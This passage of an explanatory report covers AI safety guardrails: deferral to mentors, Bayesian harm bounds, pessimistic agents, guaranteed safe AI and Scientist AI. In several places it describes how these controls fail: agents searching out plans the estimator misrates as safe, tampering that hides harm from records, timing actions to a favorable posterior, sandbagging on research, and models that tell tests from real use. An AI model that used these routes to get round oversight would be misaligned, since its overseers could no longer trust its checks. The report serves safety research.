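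The proof requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Without that condition, they prove the opposite. The possible situations can be divided into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one gives no information about the others. If there are far more regions than questions the agent can ask, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

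Even where the guarantee holds, it only ensures that the agent does about as well as its mentor. A mentor who is safe on 99.999% of steps has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe. At 99.99%, the chance is about 37%, so an agent that matched this mentor perfectly would have zero regret but would probably cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to build the application.

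A follow-up covers actions that permanently change which situations the agent can reach. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that the agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking less and less often. The upper limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the other factors in the formula, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. When n is 100, it is about 930,000, which is hardly better than asking every time. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.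 Starting from a set of existing examples could reduce the number of questions a great deal.

These theorems rule out wrong goals by construction, since the agent's only aim is to match the mentor. They also depend on a distance measure that reflects which differences between situations matter. In the coin game, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so a detector that compared images pixel by pixel would rate the new level as familiar, and the agent would never ask for help. The agent would ask in time if the measure gave heavy weight to the coin's position, but the designers would have to know that the coin mattered.

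### Speed, volume and the cost of stopping

Even an excellent recipient has limited time. The driver in the earlier example had about three seconds to react. With software agents, the problem is more often the number of cases. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 steps a day, and its uncertainty estimate flags 1% of the steps, people would have to review 5,000 cases a day. At two minutes each, this would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. A team of five would have 29 seconds per case. People with so little time may start approving everything, in which case deferring to them delays the work without providing a check.

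The company could raise the threshold so that fewer cases reach the team, but then more errors go through unflagged. The right threshold depends on the cost of deferring as well as the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong and q the chance that the recipient is wrong. If an error costs C and a deferral costs c, deferring is worthwhile when

(p − q) × C > c

Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a deferral costs $50. If the person who receives the case is wrong 5% of the time, the system should defer whenever its chance of error is above 10%. If that person is wrong 30% of the time, it should defer only above 35%. If the delay costs another $400, as it might when a production line is waiting, the thresholds rise to 50% and 75%.

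Doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous choice. A car that stops in a fast lane because it is uncertain may cause a crash, and an untreated stroke gets worse while the case waits for a specialist. Software agents can also leave work half finished. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database might delete the old copies, then find that some of the new ones look damaged and ask for help. The request is sensible, but it would have been more useful before the deletion, when the agent was confident. The agent in the mentor experiments likewise asked for help mostly after it had run past the coin.

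Developers can deal with part of this by requiring approval before irreversible steps, such as deleting data or sending money, regardless of the agent's estimated uncertainty. But someone has to list those steps in advance, and reviewers spend time on many cases that were fine.

### What deferral can buy

Unlike in the worked example, the person who receives a case can often delay the decision and get information the model didn't have. A doctor can order a biopsy, an engineer can run the proposed change on a copy of the system, and a manager can pass the case to a specialist.

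This can make a seemingly useless deferral scheme useful. In the earlier example, the person was right on 70% of the 200 deferred cases, so deferral did not reduce total errors. If a further test is available for half of those cases and raises the person's accuracy on that half to 95%, the deferred cases produce 35 errors instead of 60, and the total drops from 100 to 75. Deferring the blurry scans also helps if the hospital can take a new picture.

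Deferred cases can also become training data. When the model's uncertainty is epistemic, labels for the cases it flags are especially useful, and the next version may need less help. The agents in Plaut and colleagues' theorems become self-sufficient in this way. Training on deferred cases works only if the labels are right, because a model trained on a misled reviewer's verdicts will learn the reviewer's mistakes and become more confident in them.

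Abstaining makes sense even when nobody can yet check the work, because the pause gives people time to look for a better way to check it. They might split a long argument into steps that a person can verify, or get a proof that software can check. This helps only if somebody uses the time and the action can wait.

### Measuring the recipient

Whether deferral helps depends on the recipient's accuracy on the deferred cases. A general measure of skill, such as a doctor's accuracy on all patients, will usually overestimate this, as the Serengeti volunteers' past record did. Developers should compare the recipient with the model on the same cases and under real working conditions, including the on-screen message, the time limit and a normal day's workload. They should also have a group decide the same cases without AI, because only that comparison reveals a change like the clinicians' omitted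 treatments.

The correct answers have to come from a source other than the recipient. In the Swedish trial, they came from cancers that appeared between screenings. Where later outcomes are unavailable, developers can slip cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. These cases are less reliable when the work comes from an AI agent, because the agent may behave differently in them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

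The sample must be large enough to show whether reviewers' accuracy is above the break-even point. If a reviewer is right on 150 of 200 deferred cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 69% and 81%, a range that includes the 70% break-even point in the worked example. Reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points takes about 1,800 cases. Developers should count missed harms and false alarms separately, and report results for each group of users or patients and for new and experienced reviewers. They need to repeat the measurement after any change to the model's training, because the new version will defer different cases and its arguments for its answers may be more persuasive.

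## Using a Bayesian posterior to block harmful actions

The 1,000 software agents in the earlier example take 500,000 steps a day, far more than a team of people could check. A guardrail checks each proposed action automatically and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that would come with a mathematical guarantee, even though nobody knows the true probability of harm.

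The agent that proposes actions could be any program, including one that learned the wrong goal. A separate estimator represents the uncertainty about harm. In the coin game, the agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin. A separate estimator can avoid that problem if its designers make it track the things people care about.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues start by imagining a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits all the data so far. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Before each action, every member estimates the probability that it will cause harm. If the committee averages these estimates, the others can outweigh the correct member's. If it uses the highest estimate instead, that estimate is at least as high as the true probability, because the correct member's estimate is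 among them.

Taken literally, this rule would stop almost everything, since someone can always invent a theory in which making tea leads to disaster. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are still plausible given the data. Rank the theories by posterior, from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set if

its posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

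The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set. The guardrail calculates the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set and blocks the action if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete what looks like an old copy of a customer database, and the estimator has three theories about it.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior needed if α = 0.05 | Posterior needed if α = 0.005 |
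|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the copy | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| Some staff still use it | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.00495 |
| It is the only copy | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.009 + 0.0045 + 0.009 = 0.0225. With α at 0.05, the plausible set excludes the "only copy" theory, and the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is 0.05. With α at 0.005, the set includes that theory, and the highest harm probability is 0.90. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore allow the deletion when α is 0.05 and block it when α is 0.005.

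If these posteriors are accurate, the block is unnecessary 99 times in 100, and an operator who fully trusted the prior could reasonably use the average. The cautious rule is for operators who don't fully trust the prior. The rule's guarantee holds whichever theory is true, as long as the prior gave that theory enough weight.

### What the theorem guarantees

An agent's past actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent samples. The main theorem allows for this. Let δ be the probability of failure that the designers will accept. If

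α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one given by any theory in the plausible set. "Never" covers every step and every action the agent might propose at that step, so an agent gains nothing by searching for a lucky moment.

If the three database theories start with equal priors of 1/3, setting α to 0.05 requires a δ above 0.15, so the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 85%. Lowering α to 0.005 raises the probability to just under 98.5%.

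The proof shows that bad luck rarely makes the true theory look very implausible. It uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which does not rise on average when the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to the price of a stock that is not expected to rise. If such a stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times its current price, people could profit on average by buying it and selling if it got there. By the same reasoning, the true theory's posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below 1/20 of its prior. The plausible set always includes any theory with a posterior of at least α, so the true theory is very likely to stay in the set if α is small enough.

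The clinic example from the beginning shows how loose the theorem's bound can be. Suppose hypothesis A is true, so 90% of patients with the spot are ill, and its prior is 0.5. With δ at 0.1, the theorem gives at most a 10% chance that A's posterior ever drops below 0.05. That happens only if healthy patients outnumber ill ones by two at some point, and the actual chance of this is 1/81, or about 1.2%.

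For independent data, the paper gives a simpler rule. The estimator multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. In the database example, "nobody uses the copy" and "it is the only copy" tie with products of 0.009. The researchers' version of this guardrail blocks an action if any tied theory's harm probability is above the threshold, so it would block the deletion.

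### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these rules on a simulated "bandit", a gambling machine whose arms pay different amounts. It had ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the payout, and an arm's average payout was the number of those features it had. Individual payouts varied randomly around that average. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so the estimator could compute its posterior exactly.

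The agent favored arms that it expected to pay well. If a payout exceeded a limit, set at roughly the average payout of a typical best arm, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were therefore also the most dangerous. The researchers meant this to resemble a business in which profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for various thresholds, with four guardrails.

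| Guardrail | Harm probability it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true one | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Plausible set | The highest in the set | Depended strongly on α |
| Rule for independent data | That of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, much like the plausible set with a low α |

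With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions. The agent then earned more but exploded often, and at a threshold of 0.1 it exploded so early that its earnings fell again. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

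The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to the average, but the setting favored the average because the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same distribution that the estimator used as its prior. In practice, the prior could be badly wrong, a case the experiment did not test.

The explosions under the cheating guardrail show how risk accumulates. If each step has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a per-step threshold of about 0.0004. For the company with 500,000 steps a day, even a threshold of one in a million would allow a 39% chance of harm each day if every step were at the limit.

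In a second test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail, and the researchers checked how often the plausible set's harm estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. Because each list had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guaranteed nothing unless α was below about 0.001. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so tests of such a guardrail should measure the dangerous ones separately.

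### Agents that plan for the worst

The guardrail grew out of co-author Michael Cohen's earlier work on agents that are cautious in their own planning. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers just enough of its most probable theories of the world to cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those theories. Because this discourages it from trying anything new, the agent also hands control to a mentor when the mentor might earn much more reward.

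Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to describe the event in advance. The agent's list includes a theory that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can count against that theory before the event, so an agent that plans for the worst avoids it. The probability of failure is at most

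(1 − β) ÷ (c × prior of the true theory)

where c is the prior of the zero-reward theory divided by the prior of the true one. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and c is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. The theorem also requires that a program of limited running time could recognize the event. It offers no protection from events the mentor causes.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced the plausible set that the guardrail uses. Their agent imitates a mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it, and asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The agent goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. They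 tested the agent in a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients and about half a million possible models of the mentor. The agent asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

A later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), explains why taking the lowest probability could be safer than averaging. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for behaving differently from a base model that imitates people. If the base model averages over theories of a trusted person, then in an unfamiliar situation it must give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to the theory that, after some unprecedented event, the person will start seizing as much reward as possible. Once the event happens, an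 agent can behave that way for a total penalty of at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, however long it continues. If the penalty instead used the lowest probability given by any plausible model, one such model that ruled out the behavior would prevent it.

The researchers also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with such a penalty, and found that the trained model exploited simple behaviors to which the base model still gave some probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They could not test their alternative because nobody can compute it.

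*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues this line of work with an agent that returns control to a mentor when uncertainty makes further optimization risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. It leaves computable approximations to future work, along with how to stop the agent from building an unsafe successor.

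### Whether the true theory is on the list

The guardrail's theorem does not apply if the true theory has a prior of zero. In the clinic example, a missing hypothesis made the posterior settle on a wrong one. Bengio and colleagues give a case in which it never settles. A coin is fair, but the estimator includes only two theories, for example that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The estimator gives the 70% theory a probability above 99.9% whenever heads are ahead by ten, and does the same for the 30% theory whenever tails are ahead by ten. Both will happen repeatedly. If an action is safe under one theory and harmful under the other, an agent could wait to act until the estimator favored the theory under which the action is safe.

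*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note online by July 2026, mainly criticizes the condition that one theory on the list must be correct in every detail relevant to harm. To confirm this, developers would have to confirm that the system's model of the world is adequate. The note calls the reasoning circular because that is much of the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The note is a weak source, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model, but its argument can still be judged on its merits.

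The criticism works against a short list of theories but less well against a very long one, because the list only has to include a true theory, and developers don't have to know which one it is. They could include every theory that a computer program can express, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. This would also meet another condition in the note, that the theories be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

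A very long list of plausible theories may lead the system to block harmless actions. A common prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller. The list could then include theories that rate almost any action harmful. The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is that simple theories that fit even a huge dataset may count harmless actions as harmful. Designers also don't know the true theory's prior, so they have to guess how small α should be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below the estimated prior.

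Data collected under supervision could help a great deal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor could control the agent for a long initial period, after which the posterior becomes the new prior. The true theory might then start with a substantial weight, which would be larger if the data from that period ruled out more false theories.

People argued about this in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about the imitation paper. One commenter described a case with many false theories, each of which is right about nearly everything but causes a false alarm at a different moment. The agent has to ask for help each time, and each answer eliminates only one theory. A guardrail in the same position would refuse one harmless action after another. Cohen replied that the case was unrealistic because ordinary observations eliminate false theories in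 bulk. He thought the outcome would then depend on how probable the true theory is compared with "treacherous" ones, which predict correctly until an error would do serious damage. Nobody knows that ratio, and the commenter who described the case thought it might be astronomically unfavorable.

With an exact posterior, adding a false theory to the plausible set cannot make this guardrail less safe, because it can only raise the highest harm probability. But false theories can make the guardrail too cautious to be useful, and operators may respond by raising α until the guarantee no longer holds.

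### When a network estimates the posterior

The bandit's 1,024 theories fit in a computer's memory, but no computer can calculate a posterior over detailed theories of the whole world. In a forum post introducing the paper, one of its authors agreed that obtaining the Bayesian estimator is the hard part. He thought that doing so would probably require a way to get honest estimates of harm out of a trained system, the problem for which Friedl and colleagues proved their impossibility result. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", as distinct from a formal proof of safety.

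The plan is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. In the August 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such approximations can get closer to the true posterior as computing power grows. If so, more computing power would make the guardrail safer, whereas most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful. This benefit depends on training bringing the network closer to the posterior, including for the rare theories that predict harm.

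Small errors about those theories can change the decision. In the database example, suppose the network estimates the posterior of the "only copy" theory at 0.004 instead of 0.01. With α at 0.005, the theory drops out of the plausible set, the highest harm probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

The estimator also has to search for the most cautious plausible theory before each action, and if it misses that theory, its harm estimate will be too low. Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. They also prove a looser bound that doesn't need the set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the database example, with δ at 0.05 and a prior of 1/3, the bound is 0.009 ÷ 0.0167, or 0.54. With a prior of 0.01, it is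 18, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Another open problem is that a complete theory of the world would be too large to handle. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, much as a careful person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong. This might also remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

The last problem on their list is the most closely tied to misalignment. An agent that gets more reward when its plans pass could learn which harmful plans the estimator wrongly rates as safe, just as language models learned to exploit their reward models. If the posterior were exact and the plausible set contained the true theory, no such plans would exist, because the theorem covers every action the agent could propose. But a neural network's approximation errors make such plans possible again. In the abstract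 for a seminar talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio also suggested that training the estimator could itself create loopholes that make harm look less likely.

### Harm and recorded harm

Developers could state a rule in ordinary language instead of defining harm formally, and let the estimator assign probabilities to several interpretations, although turning such a rule into something with a probability is another open problem. They would also need data about harm. The paper leaves how to collect it to future work, but analyzes a problem that could arise with any such data.

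Two theories might differ only in what an entry of "harm" in the data means. Under the "real harm" theory, the entry appears when harm has occurred, while under the "recorded harm" theory, it appears when the recording system registers harm. As long as the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, like those of the two hypotheses about the reward in the coin game.

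Suppose an agent finds a way to do something harmful without the recording system registering it. The "recorded harm" theory gives the plan a harm probability near 0, and the "real harm" theory gives it one near 1. If their posteriors are 0.99 and 0.01, the weighted average is about 0.01, and a guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the plan. With α at 0.005, the plausible set contains both theories, so a guardrail that uses the set blocks the plan. Bengio and colleagues show that, for a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the recording system fails.

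This protection can disappear after the first failure. Suppose the two theories start out equally probable, and tampering hides some harm. The "real harm" theory gave a clean record only a 1% probability in that situation, while the "recorded harm" theory gave it 99%. The clean record cuts the posterior of the "real harm" theory from 0.5 to 0.01. A second clean record cuts it to 0.0001, and if α is 0.005, the theory then leaves the plausible set. From then on, the guardrail checks only for harm that would show up in the records. A broken sensor that missed two accidents would have the same effect.

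The guardrail therefore has to stop the first attempt at tampering. To make this more likely, the developers can count tampering as harm, so that the "real harm" theory predicts harm even when the agent has not yet done anything else. They would also need a way to inspect the records independently of the recording system, and to restore the estimator's earlier posterior if they find false records.

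### Guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail belongs to a wider family of proposals brought together in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Bengio and Russell. The paper argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, and notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

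In the guardrail, the posterior over theories is the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the comparison with the threshold is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 (no explicit model) to 5 (a proof that would hold in every possible world). They place a learned Bayesian posterior at level 2, or possibly 4 with further checks. Other approaches in the family aim for formal proofs that start from the laws of physics, which would be much stronger and harder to obtain.

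Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan it certifies for 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is a weak guarantee, and someone still has to justify the 0.1%. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But the verifier's model may be less accurate than the agent's, and the agent could then find plans whose dangers the verifier misses. Third, they argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one down, even if the final guarantee is weak.

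### The misalignment a guardrail could contain

If its assumptions held, the guardrail would limit harmful actions whatever the agent's goal, because the proof does not depend on the agent's motives. The agent might have learned the wrong goal in training, be trying to please its grader, or be hiding its aims until it could act on them. For example, the planner in the car that passes within a hand's width of cyclists may be confident, and correct, that the car will not touch them. The guardrail would still block the path if one plausible theory counted such a close pass as harmful and gave harm a high enough probability.

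The guardrail answers the objection that uncertainty estimates catch only mistakes. It can work even when the agent is competent and certain, because it depends on the estimator's uncertainty about harm. But it does not correct the agent's goal. A misaligned agent would keep proposing harmful plans, and it would have a reason to look for errors in the estimator or a way to bypass the guardrail. The developers would need ordinary security to make sure every action was checked.

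Some misaligned behavior would also fall outside the definition of harm. The coin agent harmed nobody by running past the coin. A research agent that deliberately did mediocre work might pass every check, unless the developers counted poor research as harm and had data on what it looks like. Harm can also build up from many actions that each seem acceptable, so the theories would have to predict long-term effects as well as immediate ones.

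A fixed threshold also ignores the risk of not acting. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of serious harm with a treatment and a 30% chance without it. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the treatment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026) instead compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), for acting and for abstaining. These are −1.39 with the treatment and −0.85 without it, so treatment lowers the log-odds by 0.54 and their guardrail allows it.

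The guarantee in their newer safety argument also differs from the 2024 bound. It covers harm as the posterior predicts it, rather than harm under the unknown true theory. It therefore doesn't require the true theory to be on the list, but it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior fails to predict. It also excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

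## Training a predictor on calibrated beliefs instead of goals

A guardrail offers little protection if the system that estimates harm has learned a goal of its own. The harm bound does not provide a way to train an honest estimator. Yoshua Bengio, first author of the paper on the bound, proposes training a system only to hold calibrated beliefs (probability estimates) about the world. He hopes such a system would never acquire goals. If he is right, better handling of uncertainty could prevent misalignment in the predictor itself, as well as block harmful actions by other systems.

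Bengio calls the design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan, and Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical safety case for the design's central component, the predictor, in 2026. The nonprofit LawZero is developing the design. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

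The 2025 paper traces unintended goals to the two main steps in training current models. Imitating human text can teach a model the goals of the people who wrote it, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for bringing about results. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means favoring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because its training favors winning, whereas a classifier fitted to data is not goal-directed unless its developers give one class extra weight. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would output only probabilities.

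### Separating claims from facts

Calibration alone would not make such a system honest. The 2025 paper concedes that carefully calibrated inference "does not prevent an AI from exhibiting deception and bias". A model's probabilities can match what people write without matching what is true. Suppose 70% of the web pages that discuss a drug call it safe, mostly because its manufacturer wrote them. A language model that gives "safe" a 70% chance of being the next word is calibrated about the text, even if the drug is dangerous.

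Scientist AI's developers would therefore relabel the training data, a step they call contextualization. They would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the society made this claim. Whether the claim itself is true becomes a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer because the data do not show it directly.

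Suppose a manufacturer calls its drug safe 95% of the time when the drug is safe and 90% of the time when it is unsafe. An independent laboratory reports a safe drug as unsafe 10% of the time and an unsafe drug as unsafe 80% of the time. If the drug is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Evidence so far | The drug is safe | The manufacturer's next statement will call it safe |
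|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 93% |
| The manufacturer calls it safe | 51% | 93% |
| The laboratory then reports it unsafe | 12% | 91% |

A model that only imitated the manufacturer would need just the last column. To explain the laboratory's report as well, the predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. In practice it would also have to learn how reliable each source is.

Whenever a source asserts something, training must include the truth of that assertion among the possible explanations. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain the data, and the predictor estimates their probabilities. The predictor is trained to match the posterior given the whole relabeled dataset. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabeling must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.

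### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate predictor could still influence the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

A forecast can have the same effect without anyone cheating. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 20%, depositors leave their money in and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average Brier penalty (the squared error of the forecast) is 0.16 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Training that scored the system on what happened after publication would therefore favor the 99% forecast, which makes the bank much more likely to fail.

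Scientist AI's training would rule out this kind of feedback. The developers finalize the dataset before training starts. The effects of the predictor's answers may not influence the scoring, the updates to the network, or the choice of which saved version to keep. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. It treats a published answer as an intervention, a change imposed from outside that can affect the future but carries no information about the past. In the bank example, it could predict that either forecast would come true if published. Ordinary code called the scaffold, which surrounds the predictor, would choose between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the less harmful one. The scaffold would also handle other actions, such as searching a database or running a program.

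The formal definition involves swapping possible futures. A permitted swap, σ, leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every permitted swap σ

A question contains information x and asks for the probability of a statement y. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike.

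In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and a predictor announces the probability that it will move right. Any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. A predictor that steered the marker toward +10 might announce 75% at both +5 and −5. The definition forbids this because its answers must be consistent when left and right are swapped, so 75% at +5 requires 25% at −5. But it allows the predictor to steer the marker toward 0 by announcing 25% at +5 and 75% at −5. The definition therefore protects only against steering toward outcomes that some permitted swap would change. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open how much protection the definition gives in realistic cases.

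They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. Ordinary errors will almost certainly make a trained network violate the definition, so they require only the training process to satisfy it. They add that even this is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

### What a dangerous predictor would have to do

The scaffold applies the 2026 paper's log-odds guardrail to the predictor's own answers and withholds any that would add too much risk of a harm the designers specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

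The same predictor answers questions and estimates the harm its answers might do. A harmful answer therefore gets past an otherwise sound guardrail only if the predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, over its whole deployment behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They measure this increase using the exact posterior.

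The argument covers harms that one mistake is unlikely to cause. In its hypothetical example, a mental health chatbot seriously harms 100 users through gradual influence, which takes 100 critical messages to each user. The plan succeeds only if a predictor acting as the guardrail wrongly passes all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

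Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Independence matters because one flaw can cause many errors. If one predictor in a million fails to recognize gradual manipulation, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the fraction of dangerous predictors would be about one in a million. Training must include questions about harm, which would penalize this flaw but might not remove it completely.

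### The bound and what it assumes

The safety theorem groups predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. It then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

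The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R, so the overall fraction, an average across the bands, is too. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and nobody can compute either directly in practice. Random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's, so measuring R by sampling them would be especially hard in the bands that matter most.

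The argument that R is small is geometric. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a harmful plan depends on 100 of those dimensions. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those 100. If the plan requires at least 10% to fall there, the chance is below 10⁻³¹³ by the paper's formula. But the formula assumes every direction is equally likely, and Bengio and colleagues note that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary easily.

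Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect a small C. Training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so nothing directly pushes training toward dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident if they tend to share features that it does reward.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the paper's definitions |
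| Statements labeled as facts keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions it will face | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Argued, with a proof under further assumptions |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Assumed |
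| C × R limits the chance of a dangerous predictor | Proved if such a C exists |

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It proposes training many predictors and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not confirm it. The paper also proposes testing whether information available during training, such as the size of the updates, can identify a stand-in for the dangerous group. If it can, training might favor that group too.

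The paper's appendix gives a simpler result that does not rely on the assumption about C. If enough computing power brings the predictor to the exact posterior, and the posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail, then the trained system becomes safe enough in the limit. That result does not guarantee the safety of a predictor whose training stops earlier, as training always does in practice.

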